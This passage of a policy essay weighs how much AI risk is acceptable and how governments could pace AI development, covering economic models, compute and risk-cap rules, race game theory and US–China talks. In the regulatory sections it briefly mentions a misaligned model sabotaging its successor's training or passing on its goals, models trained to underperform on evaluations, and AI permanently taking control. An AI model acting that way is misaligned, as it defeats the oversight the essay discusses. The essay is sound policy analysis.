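That is a fair defence of doing the exercise, but the omission changes the numbers a great deal. Someone who values humanity's survival as much as 1,400 extra years of their own life, and who expects humanity to survive without superintelligence, would value launching at (1 − x) × 2,800 and never launching at 1,440. The most risk they should accept is therefore 49% rather than 97%.

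Another objection is that the model assumes superintelligence would nearly abolish death. Bostrom calls its life expectancy of 1,400 years conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents, infections and suicides. But the case for hurrying depends largely on superintelligence preventing ageing. If people could expect only 60 years and the risk started at 20%, the reduction in risk needed to justify waiting would fall from 1.9 percentage points to 0.3.

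Other research might also slow ageing without risking extinction, and Bostrom agrees that this would justify a longer wait. He writes that if people became confident that deaths from ageing would drop by 90% within five years, no more people would die during 50 years of safety work than would die now during a wait of less than ten years. However, he treats this scenario as a variation on the main model, and thinks it is more likely if superintelligence is still several decades away. The main model would have been more informative if it had included the probability that other medical research succeeds, since the whole argument depends on there being no other treatment.

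### Counting future generations

Bostrom reached a very different conclusion in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), taking the impersonal view. He argued that every moment of delay in settling the universe wastes an enormous number of possible lives, but that extinction would waste all of them. If the future could last a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses 1% of it, which is about as much as we would gain by raising the chance of survival by one percentage point. So even an extremely long delay is worthwhile if it makes survival slightly more likely.

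On this view, individual deaths from old age hardly affect the timing. The reason not to wait is that something else might destroy humanity first. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a one-year delay would reduce the risk from AI by about 1% and add 0.0001% from natural causes such as asteroids. The first number is very uncertain, but even if it were a thousand times too high, the delay would still be worthwhile by that comparison. Human-made dangers are larger than natural ones. Ord put the existential risk from engineered pandemics at one in 30 over a century, or about 0.03% a year. That is still far below the 2.5% yearly death rate in the person-affecting model.

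The two views can therefore lead to opposite conclusions from the same facts. Suppose the risk is 5% now and ten more years of work would reduce it to 1%. In Bostrom's 2026 model, waiting cuts average remaining life from 1,330 years to about 1,090, so people should launch now. On the impersonal view, people should wait, because waiting adds four percentage points to humanity's chance of survival and loses only perhaps 0.3 points to engineered pandemics. Both views would support waiting two years if the work done in that time cut the risk from 20% to 5%. Amodei's extra year or two would therefore be worthwhile even in Bostrom's model, provided it achieves anything close to what Amodei hopes.

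The impersonal view implies that, with a billion years at stake, reducing the risk by one in a million would justify a delay of a thousand years. About 60 billion people would die in that time at today's rate. Many people find this much harder to accept than the idea that future generations matter.

It also doesn't favour every kind of delay. If most of the future's value depends on eventually building superintelligence, never building it is nearly as bad as extinction. So a moratorium with a 5% chance of becoming permanent would have to cut the risk of extinction by more than about five percentage points to be worthwhile. Bostrom warns that a pause presented as brief could become permanent.

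### How much risk is wealth worth?

Economists have mostly asked how much risk people should accept for faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks when to switch off an AI that raises consumption by 10% for each year it runs but has a 1% chance of killing everyone in each of those years.

People in the United States value a year of life at about $250,000, judging by what they will pay to avoid danger. That is about six times average annual consumption, which is about $40,000. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as this ratio is below the growth rate divided by the risk, which here is 10. As people get richer, they value survival more relative to extra spending, so the ratio rises and eventually reaches 10.

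How soon people should switch the AI off depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, and the ratio rises by the natural logarithm of the factor by which consumption grows. For the ratio to rise from 6 to 10, consumption has to grow by a factor of e⁴, or about 55, which takes 40 years and carries a 33% risk of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, with a curvature of 2 in the standard formula, the ratio is 7c − 1, where c is consumption relative to today's. It reaches 10 when c is 1.57, which takes 4.5 years and carries a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the limit is 5 rather than 10. Since the ratio is already 6, people should never switch the AI on.

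Jones also considers a single gamble, in which AI either kills everyone immediately or brings lasting benefits. The highest acceptable risks are:

| How fast extra consumption loses value | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (near-logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| Faster (curvature 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| Faster still (curvature 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

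In the lower rows, infinite wealth adds little to the acceptable risk. With a curvature of 2, wellbeing has a ceiling of 7 on a scale where the average American is already at 6. Longer life has no such ceiling, so halving the death rate raises the acceptable risk a lot. This agrees with Bostrom's result that the hope of living longer is the strongest reason to take a large risk, while getting rich is a weak one.

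Giving the future more weight can raise the acceptable risk in Jones's model. If AI halves the death rate, that risk can exceed 90%, because each generation lives longer and the population grows faster. People in the model must choose between having AI now and never having it, and anyone who cares about future generations loses a lot by choosing never. In *Astronomical Waste*, people can wait and still get the benefits.

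Jones notes that it may be best to delay until safety work has reduced the risk. Houlden's *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extended the model to allow a pause. In August 2025 he reported an error in the code that calculated the best length for a pause. In the corrected version, pausing is best in some cases.

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach the most cautious estimates. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes human extinction or something similarly bad. They suppose that AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%, and they discount the future at 3%. Society should then accept a risk of up to 45% under logarithmic utility, but no more than 0.28% with a utility curvature of 1.5, which they consider realistic.

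The 0.28% figure is hard to believe. The results behind it imply that today's consumption is about 47,000 times the level at which life stops being worth living, so someone who spends $47,000 a year would still rather live on $2 a year than die. With a curvature of 1.5, people already have 99.5% of the greatest possible wellbeing, which leaves little for AI to add. The results also imply that a year of life is worth about 430 years' consumption, compared with six in Jones's data. Changing that value to six, and nothing else in the formula, raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

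Growiec and Prettner's argument for spending more on safety holds up better. They calculate that, under logarithmic utility, people should give up 87.5% of their consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. If a year of life is worth six years' consumption, the figure is still about 80%. Actual safety spending is a tiny fraction of that.

### Is standing still safe?

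Jones compares a world with AI to one with no existential risk. But nuclear weapons and engineered viruses already exist, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that this changes the answer. They distinguish risk that comes with time from risk that comes with progress.

For risk that comes with time, the hazard (the chance of a catastrophe each year, given that none has happened yet) depends on a society's technology. It stays high until people invent or can afford better protection. Suppose humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology that takes ten years at the current pace, with a hazard of 1% a year. Its chance of surviving is 90%. If it moves twice as fast, the danger lasts five years and the chance rises to 95%. At half speed, the chance falls to 82%. If progress stops partway through, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later. The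 same is true at any speed if no safe period lies ahead.

Faster growth may also bring the safe period closer by making people richer. Poor societies accept dangerous technologies because they badly need the output, and they become more willing to give some of it up as they grow richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner show that if policymakers respond sensibly, risk can rise and then fall as an economy grows, as some kinds of pollution have done. They accept that bad enough policy can reverse this result.

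Risk that comes with progress depends on developing something new. If humanity performs ten experiments that each have a 1% chance of disaster, it has a 90% chance of surviving whether they take five years or fifty. Only cancelling some of the experiments would improve those odds. Speed does matter if hurrying makes each experiment more dangerous. If doing two a year raised the risk of each to 2%, the chance of survival would fall to 82%. A passage from the newest version of the paper, quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), says that faster growth raises the total risk in such cases, but that the safest growth rate is still above zero if any risk comes with time. The December 2025 abstract says the safest rate "may easily be high".

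Training an AI more capable than any before it looks more like one of these experiments, and developers who rush have less time to test each model. So the part of the theory in which slowing down can help fits AI best. But a slower AI industry might also take longer to produce defences against engineered viruses.

The conclusion in favour of speed also applies to technology as a whole. A society that paused frontier AI while continuing to develop vaccines would still be advancing technologically. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may well reduce pandemic risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research.

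## What rules could hold AI development to a chosen pace?

In Bostrom's and Jones's models, somebody can choose a launch date or an acceptable risk, and everyone will keep to it. In practice, a government would have to write a rule and send inspectors to check that companies follow it. Inspectors can count chips fairly easily, but finding out what the chips are doing is harder, and judging a model's capabilities is harder still. The rule is meant to reduce the chance that a model will cause a catastrophe, but nobody has a reliable way to measure that chance. So anyone designing a rule has to weigh how closely a measure tracks the risk against how easily inspectors can check it.

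In early August 2026, a week after the employees' letter, the AI Futures Project published four options for American law. The group put them together in less than a week and calls them tentative. It would begin with a pause, the easiest option to enforce, and move to more precise rules as inspectors gained experience.

### Limits on compute

The government could impose a pause by ordering frontier companies to use all their compute for inference, meaning running finished models for outside customers. An inspector would only have to confirm that no training was going on. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), cites research that found cloud providers can already tell training from inference. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do this now with almost no preparation, but sees a pause as a stopgap. Companies could stockpile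 training data to use when the pause ended, and their human researchers would go on finding cheaper ways to run models.

Its next option lets training continue on a small scale. Companies would have to use at least, say, 70% of their compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. Gan cites one frontier company's 2026 accounts, in which at most 27% of spending on compute went to serving paying customers. That company would have to raise this share to at least 70%.

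Safety research is hard to tell from capabilities research, and many experiments are both. The AI Futures Project would make companies publish the code and results from their safety compute, so that nobody has to separate the two. A company that secretly used this compute to improve its products would pay for all of it but share the benefit with its competitors. But companies might keep their best code out of safety experiments to avoid leaking it, and research on outdated code is less useful. The group would therefore start with a 5% minimum for safety compute, let auditors approve some redactions, and raise the minimum once the policy seemed to work.

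Companies could also cheat on the customers' share. For example, a company could sell inference to a friendly firm, which would use it to generate training data and sell the data back, or it could train on records of its customers' conversations. The AI Futures Project would forbid both. It also wants auditors inside each company, with nearly the access an employee has, and protection for whistleblowers.

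The AI Futures Project calculates that, even if nobody cheated, most of the extra time from fixed shares would come while models were still fairly weak. It would prefer to have that time later, when there would be more dangerous models to study. The limit also weakens as compute grows. If a company's compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, then in 20 months 5% of its compute will equal 50% of what it has today.

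### Limits on which models do AI research

Recursive self-improvement depends on companies using their newest models to build the next ones, so a rule could require them to use older models for that work. The AI Futures Project suggests a lag of about nine months. At the rate of progress METR measured, a nine-month-old model can complete tasks less than a fifth as long as the newest model can.

Under this rule, the public would normally get a model before its developer could use it for research, which would give other people time to react. A misaligned model would also have to wait before it could sabotage the training of its successor. People who doubt that AI will greatly speed up AI research have little reason to object, because if they are right, the rule would hardly slow anything.

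Inspectors would have a harder job under this rule than under a pause, because they would have to look at what a model has been doing and decide whether it counts as AI research. For instance, companies have used models for years to write code that filters data. Exceptions for testing, monitoring and safety research would make the rule less burdensome but give companies more ways around it.

Amodei proposes a shorter version, which Lifland quotes. After developing a model with "significantly greater capabilities", a company would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified government agency could extend the wait substantially. A company could avoid the wait by making many small improvements and saying that none of them was significant.

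Anthropic's own wait is 14 days, though it could grow, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the median delay from each measure:

| Measure | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60–90 day wait | about 2 months later | 3.5–5 months later |
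| 14-day wait | about 2 weeks later | about 4 weeks later |

The total delay can exceed a single wait because delays build up. Researchers who have to use an older model finish the next one later, and then they have to wait again. These estimates are very uncertain. They assume that companies always keep to the rule and that the longer wait applies to every small improvement from January 2027, an assumption Lifland calls generous.

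In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The delay may still be worthwhile for the six weeks of work on security and alignment, even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same date.

### A cap on risk

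All these rules slow AI even if slowing it makes no one safer. The AI Futures Project's last option limits the danger directly. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming period, and the government would require that chance to stay below a limit such as 1% a month.

That is a very high risk to permit. If three companies each took this risk for 18 months, the chance that at least one of them caused a catastrophe would be about 42%. US aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour. The AI Futures Project chose 1% because it thinks developing AI at full speed would be much worse. It estimates that full speed would carry a 75% chance of AI permanently taking control, and that a country acting alone could reduce this only to about 40% without losing its lead. It also thinks companies would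 find even 1% very hard to achieve.

A good risk cap would reward companies for making AI development safer. If a company caught a model trying to pass on its own goals to its successor, the cap would give the company a strong reason to stop using that model, which a limit on compute would not. Companies might also agree to use safer methods that need ten times as much computation, since that would lower all their risk scores. A company that could show its models were safe could develop AI faster.

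But the assessors would have no record of past AI catastrophes to check their estimates against. If one said 0.5% and another said 5%, nobody could show which was wrong. Companies would press for low numbers, and a hostile government could use high ones to punish a company it disliked. A compute limit would be harder to misuse this way because it is the same for everyone. METR has already published a risk report based on information from several companies, but did not put a number on the risk.

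In August the AI Futures Project called a well-run risk cap its best guess at the ideal system. By December it had published a post titled "Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now" (a safety case is an evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough), and Lifland was recommending caps on the compute that companies use for AI research. Lifland says Amodei would instead block models that reach certain capability levels unless safety and security have improved to match. Lifland's position seems more practical for now, because a crude rule that inspectors can enforce will probably do more good than a precise one based on numbers nobody can check.

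### Measuring the pace

If a government limits compute, someone still has to measure AI capabilities to tell whether the limits are working. The AI Futures Project suggests a measure like the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score, but with more weight on risky abilities such as AI research. Some of the tests would have to be secret so that companies could not train for them. Inspectors would also need to test unreleased models that companies use internally.

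A company could train its models to do badly on the tests. Inspectors might catch this by giving a model extra training on AI research tasks and seeing whether its score jumped, or by having other AI systems search the company's research records for signs that it had done so.

Honest errors also matter, especially under a tighter limit. Suppose a government allowed METR's time horizon to double every 7.2 months instead of today's 3.6. If METR overestimated one model's horizon by a factor of 2.3, that model would look more than eight months ahead of schedule, twice the error at today's pace. A regulator could then wrongly halt a company for most of a year. If METR instead underestimated the horizon by the same factor, the regulator could miss a jump of the same size.

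Measurement also affects when to begin. The AI Futures Project is confident that strict pacing should start around the time AI can fully automate software engineering, though its members disagree about whether it should start now. But AI may pass a more dangerous point while people are still arguing about whether it has reached this one. The group wants trials to begin immediately so that inspectors can practise, especially trials of a minimum safety share of 5–20%.

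### Why the limit should change as people learn

Economists have studied a simpler version of the problem, in which nobody yet knows whether a new technology is dangerous. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman argued in 2024 that society should adopt such a technology gradually while learning about its harms. That way, few people will rely on it if it proves dangerous, and adoption can speed up if no harm appears. They also found that when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, it can be better to adopt a more promising technology more slowly.

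People can learn about a technology as time passes, but they also learn by using it, as doctors did with the rare side effects of vaccines. Gan notes that the economist Joshua Gans found that learning through use generally favours faster adoption. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines both kinds of learning. In its model, waiting delays the benefits, while scaling up risks a mistake that nobody can undo. The company may know more than the regulator, and it cares too little about harm to others or gains too much from success.

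One paper shows that the best protection against the worst case is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the technology can advance in each period and changes with new information. The regulator works out the path it would follow if it controlled the technology itself, and makes that path the legal maximum. For example, it might allow training runs of up to 10 times today's size this year, and 30 times today's size next year if nothing alarming happens.

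If the company goes as fast as the law allows, society gets the regulator's plan. If the company stops at six times, it has presumably learned something worrying or wants to keep its options open in case it does. Since the company is more willing to take risks than society is, a danger that makes the company hesitate should worry society even more. So slowing down should be good for society too, and either way the result is at least as good as the regulator's plan. Under a looser limit, the company could go too fast because it is too optimistic.

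A regulator could add payments to the same limit and keep this guarantee. But it might later want to change the payments, and a company that expected this could alter its behaviour to influence them. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the limit without payments is the only version the regulator would never have reason to rewrite. This is valuable for AI because companies might otherwise put more effort into lobbying for the next change than into following the rule.

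The theorem doesn't give a number for the limit, however, and it assumes a regulator who can see how far the technology has advanced and who acts in society's interest. Setting the limit to get the best worst case can also hold back safe AI, because a company that knows AI is safe but can't prove it must still obey the limit. And because the theory treats an advance as permanent, a regulator who gets bad news can only freeze the limit where it is, even if the news comes too late.

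### Can a rule promise both safety and speed?

A rule that fixes how companies divide their compute makes the delay fairly predictable but leaves the risk uncertain, while a cap on risk does the reverse. Governments would like to promise both a limit on risk and a deadline that keeps a rival from catching up. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) works out when that is possible.

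His scenario starts when AI can fully automate software engineering and ends when it outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months. The deadline allows another 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American progress halted. Development can therefore take 30 months at most.

Without any safety research, the danger from running the final model would be about 57 times the monthly ceiling. Safety research would have to halve that danger about 5.8 times to reach the ceiling. If a company uses all its compute for safety research, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the work takes at least 17 months, which is within the 30 allowed. But if safety research is half as productive as Gan assumes, the work takes at least 34 months, and no rule can meet both the ceiling and the 30-month limit. The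 break-even point is a little under three-fifths of the assumed productivity.

Even above that point, the company needs compute to build the final model. Gan proposes that it spend the first year entirely on safety research, without making its models more capable, and then follow the original development path a year late. During that year its compute quadruples, so work that would have taken half its compute now takes an eighth, and the rest can go to safety. This plan keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as he assumes. At that level the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed in the main scenario.

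Customers would get no service until month 30 and would lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. A company with no customers for that long would have very little revenue, yet Gan assumes that its compute keeps growing as before, and someone would have to pay for those chips. A milder version looks more realistic. If safety research is as productive as he assumes, 7.5 months of learning is enough, and customers lose 4.1% of the value.

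The scenario's inputs are judgments rather than measurements. The 18 months, the 75% and the 12 months all come from the AI Futures Project's worked example, and the productivity of safety research comes from it indirectly. Gan took the group's guess that regulation could reduce the risk from 75% to 40%, treated the regulation as a 12-month pause, and calculated that safety research at its usual level must remove 8.3% of the remaining danger each month. Nobody has measured that figure. The scenario cannot show that a year of safety work would be enough, because it starts from a guess about how much a year would achieve.

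Other forecasters put the risk much lower. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher said 5–10%. His break-even points stay the same at that level of risk because he lowers the ceiling in proportion, but customers would give up the same services to remove a much smaller danger.

Some of the protection may not require slower progress. In his paper on allocating compute, Gan finds that moving compute from customers to safety research, mostly early on, would cut the risk from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. Customers would lose 11.5% of the services they would have received during those 18 months. These estimates rely on the same guesses, but they suggest that governments should consider a minimum share of compute for safety research even if they reject a slowdown.

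### What companies have agreed to, and what the law requires

No federal measure adopted so far sets a pace for AI development. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary review of frontier models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. On 29 September, he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with OpenAI's president and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia.

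The two-page accord calls for four layers of control at each company, as Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The company monitors what its models can do and how well aligned they are, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team checks that this monitoring works, and an independent outside auditor checks it again. A board committee receives all the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

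This would give outsiders a better view of what happens inside the companies, if the auditors are competent and independent. But the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company could comply fully while doubling the speed of its research. The accord does say it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, and the companies agreed to keep meeting to develop standards.

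Amodei's November outline for a federal law goes further. It has five principles:

1. **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using it internally, and would publicly disclose serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test frontier models.
3. **Embedded evaluators.** Independent evaluators would have roughly the access of employees, so they could check that safety practices work as described.
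4. **A speed limit on self-improvement.** This is the wait of 60 to 90 days.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Companies would take the time they need to make more capable models safe.

He also wants the government to be able to block the training, internal use or release of a model that poses an unacceptable risk, under a defined procedure that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any procedure can avoid contested judgments while the science of assessing risk is so poor. Inspectors would need the assessments, tests and evaluators to enforce almost any rule that slowed AI, though these would not slow it by themselves.

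Amodei thinks a federal law should set a minimum standard and let states go further in most areas. California already requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Mowshowitz also quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the law should not protect a company from being sued for harm it causes through carelessness. Mowshowitz agrees, but adds that liability alone is not enough. One reason is that a lawsuit comes after the harm, and a catastrophe could cost far more than any company could pay.

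The essay endorses the MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security bills already before Congress. They are meant to hold back China and would not limit how fast American companies develop AI.

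## Can one company or country slow down if others do not?

A rule made in Washington does not bind a laboratory in Hangzhou, and a promise by Anthropic does not bind OpenAI. Opponents of a slowdown say that a careful developer who slows down makes nobody safer and only lets a less careful one take the lead. This is the best practical objection to slowing AI. Whether it is right depends largely on how dangerous the race to develop AI is.

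### When it pays to stop alone

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, meaning that each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, but both would be better off if both stopped.

Suppose laboratories A and B can each race to build superintelligence or stop. Winning the race with a safe system is worth 10 points, losing it costs 10, and a catastrophe costs everyone 90. If both stop, both get zero. If both race, each is equally likely to win. Each laboratory that races also has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, whether or not it is ahead. A's average scores are then:

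| 2% risk from each racer | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0 | −11.6 |
| **A races** | +8.0 | −3.6 |

If A races alone, it has a 98% chance of gaining 10 points and a 2% chance of losing 90, for an average gain of 8. If both race, the chances of winning and losing the race cancel out, but the chance of a catastrophe rises to about 4%, so each loses 3.6 points on average. A does better by racing whether or not B races, and the same is true for B. So both race and average −3.6, although each would get zero if neither raced.

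Now suppose the risk from each racer is 20%:

| 20% risk from each racer | B stops | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A stops** | 0 | −26.0 |
| **A races** | −10.0 | −32.4 |

Now A does better by stopping, whether or not B races. If B races and A stops, A will probably lose, but the chance of a catastrophe falls from 36% to 20%, which matters more. With these scores, stopping alone becomes the better choice once the risk from each racer passes about 11%.

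This result depends on the second racer adding to the danger. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, mostly assumes that only the winner's system matters, because the first superintelligence could block or defeat any later one. In that case, if both laboratories race at a 20% risk, A's score is −18 instead of −32.4. A should then stop if B stops but race if B races. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, where assurance that the other player will stop matters more than punishment for racing.

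Whether to race also depends on how bad losing would be. Someone who thinks living under a rival's AI would be as bad as extinction should race whenever the rival does, however high the risk.

### Irving's claim and the replies

Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, argued in August 2026 that the laboratories were not in a prisoner's dilemma. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that it was not rational for anyone at a frontier laboratory to do capabilities research. Irving thought the situation was very dangerous, as in the second table. He added that if one laboratory stops, others can stop more easily. The tables don't show this effect because they hold B's choice fixed. He said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that agreement among fewer than ten people might be enough for a slowdown.

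Irving said that his conclusion depends on how dangerous the situation is. Mowshowitz was not ready to agree, but he was much less sure than he had been two weeks earlier. Axios took the more common view that any laboratory or country slowing down alone risks commercial, strategic and technological defeat.

Hunter Ash, quoted in the philosophy teacher's essay, objects that AI lacks the deterrence that has kept nuclear weapons from being used. A country can build a nuclear weapon without using it, and if it does use it, its enemy can retaliate. If superintelligence takes effect as soon as someone builds it, a country that stopped could not retaliate against one that secretly carried on. This is a good reason to want inspections, but it does not make racing safe, because the country that carries on may also lose control of its system.

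Amodei has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong at 10–25%. In the example above, the break-even point of 11% for each of two racers amounts to a total risk of about 21%, so his range includes values on both sides of it. If Anthropic alone stopped, many of its customers and some of its researchers would go to competitors, so the total risk would fall by less than the table suggests.

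### What the race models find

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models a race in which each team chooses how much safety to give up for speed. A team's score is its skill minus its effort on safety, and the highest score wins. If the winner's AI is safe, the winner gets 1 and the others get 1 − e, where e is "enmity", or how much they mind losing. If the winner's AI is unsafe, everyone gets zero.

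When no team knows anyone's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1. Here n is the number of teams, e measures how much each team minds losing to another, and μ measures how much skill matters compared with cutting corners. If μ is 1 and the teams are complete enemies (e = 1), two teams accept a 50% risk of disaster and four accept 75%. If μ is still 1 but two teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), they take no risk.

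The teams take more risk when they know each other's skill. For two complete enemies, the average risk rises from 50% to 67%, because a leader who sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. So inspectors may do more good by reporting whether a company is keeping its promises than by revealing how capable its newest model is.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and makes disaster more likely. With enough firms, they keep racing even though each expects to be worse off, on average, if any of them succeeds. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where she teaches, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. This resembles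 the stag hunt more than the second table, because one firm's withdrawal does too little to prevent the catastrophe.

The same model gives some support to going first. If one firm can convincingly commit to moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. Anthropic's promise to let in outside evaluators is more convincing than a statement of good intentions. Amodei describes another way for restraint to spread. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. That may work for safety research or audits, but it is less likely to work for a long delay, which would hurt a company far more than losing a few recruits.

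In the model, restricting compute does not always help. When there are only a few firms, giving each more resources can reduce the risk, because they spend some of the extra on safety.

### Why companies can't simply agree

Companies could agree to slow down together, but competition law makes this risky. The Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Companies that break it can face criminal penalties, and people they harm can sue for three times their losses. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to hold back better models for six months, a court could treat this as an agreement between competitors to limit what they sell.

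Good intentions are not much of a defence in an antitrust case. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the carmakers settled. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that it would lead to unsafe work. The court would not accept the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

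A company can lawfully pause by itself, and companies can usually share safety research. But Amodei says some of the most useful kinds of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support. Congress could solve this legal problem by imposing the same limit on all companies. Hammond's proposed consortium would rely on something like section 708 of the Defense Production Act, which lets the government approve voluntary agreements between competitors and protect the participants from antitrust claims. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate supplies of medical equipment for Covid-19. Hammond admits that his proposal defers the question of China.

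### How much delay can the United States afford?

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. The AI Futures Project estimates about a year. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that China was "probably many years behind" on chips, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). These estimates are compatible because a country that makes much worse chips can still build good models with chips it buys or rents abroad.

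If the United States leads China by six months, it can delay by six months in total before China catches up, either by stopping for six months or by working at half speed for a year. Amodei wants an extra year or two for alignment. Even one year is twice the delay that a six-month lead allows, so getting that time would require either a longer lead or slower progress in China.

The lead may also shrink when American companies release their best models. US security agencies said in September that DeepSeek, Alibaba and two other Chinese developers had been "distilling" American models, or training their own models on the American models' answers. Associated Press (2026) reported that China objected to the accusation. If the agencies are right, a slowdown might reduce the American lead by less than the simple calculation suggests. Chinese companies could still catch up with existing models,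 but they would have fewer new ones to copy and might find it harder to overtake American companies.

Some writers doubt that a lead of a few months matters so much. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot stop while China continues, but asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy and alliances also matter. He also asks why we should assume that Americans would still control an AI powerful enough to outweigh all of those. Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn’t Real*, go further, saying that the race is not worth running.

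### Four American positions

President Trump opposes both slowing AI development and regulating it globally. At his meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The investor David Sacks, who helped write the administration's 2025 AI plan, "Winning the Race", has accused Anthropic of using fear to get rules that favour it. Bessent said a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

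This position makes sense if the risk is low and the United States is likely to win. Suppose it has a 75% chance of winning instead of 50%, and the risk from each side is 2%. The U.S. score in the first table when both sides race then rises from −3.6 to +1.2, so it would rather race than have both sides stop. At a 3% risk from each side, the score is −0.6 and a joint stop is better. So Trump's refusal to negotiate limits depends heavily on his belief that the warnings are exaggerated.

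Amodei wants to restrict China's access to chips while also talking to its government. In September he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment for making them, and to stop chip smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad. This would lengthen the American lead and so allow a longer slowdown, but it also gives China a reason to suspect that slowing down is a way to keep it behind. China's commerce ministry said Amodei's essay showed once again that the United States wants "technological hegemony" in AI (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang pointed out that Amodei wants China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the gap.

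The AI Futures Project wants the pause to come before the talks partly to show China that the United States is serious. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, Lifland would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing, while trying to slow China down. But negotiations take time. The first US–Soviet agreement to limit nuclear missiles took two and a half years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead. A three-month pause would use up a quarter to a half of that lead, which may be worth it to find out whether China is interested, but an open-ended pause would be much riskier.

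In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) propose that the two governments exchange technical advice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, without negotiating an arms-control deal or discussing export controls. This would be easier to achieve than an arms-control deal, but it would not slow AI development.

### What China and the United States have agreed

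In May 2026, after Trump visited Beijing, China's foreign ministry said the two governments would hold talks on AI. Its spokesman said they should work together both to develop AI and to govern it better, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). In Shenzhen, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep it under human control, according to Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Neither Xi nor the ministry called for slower development in these statements. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, published a commentary complaining that China has not publicly set out clear aims for the talks.

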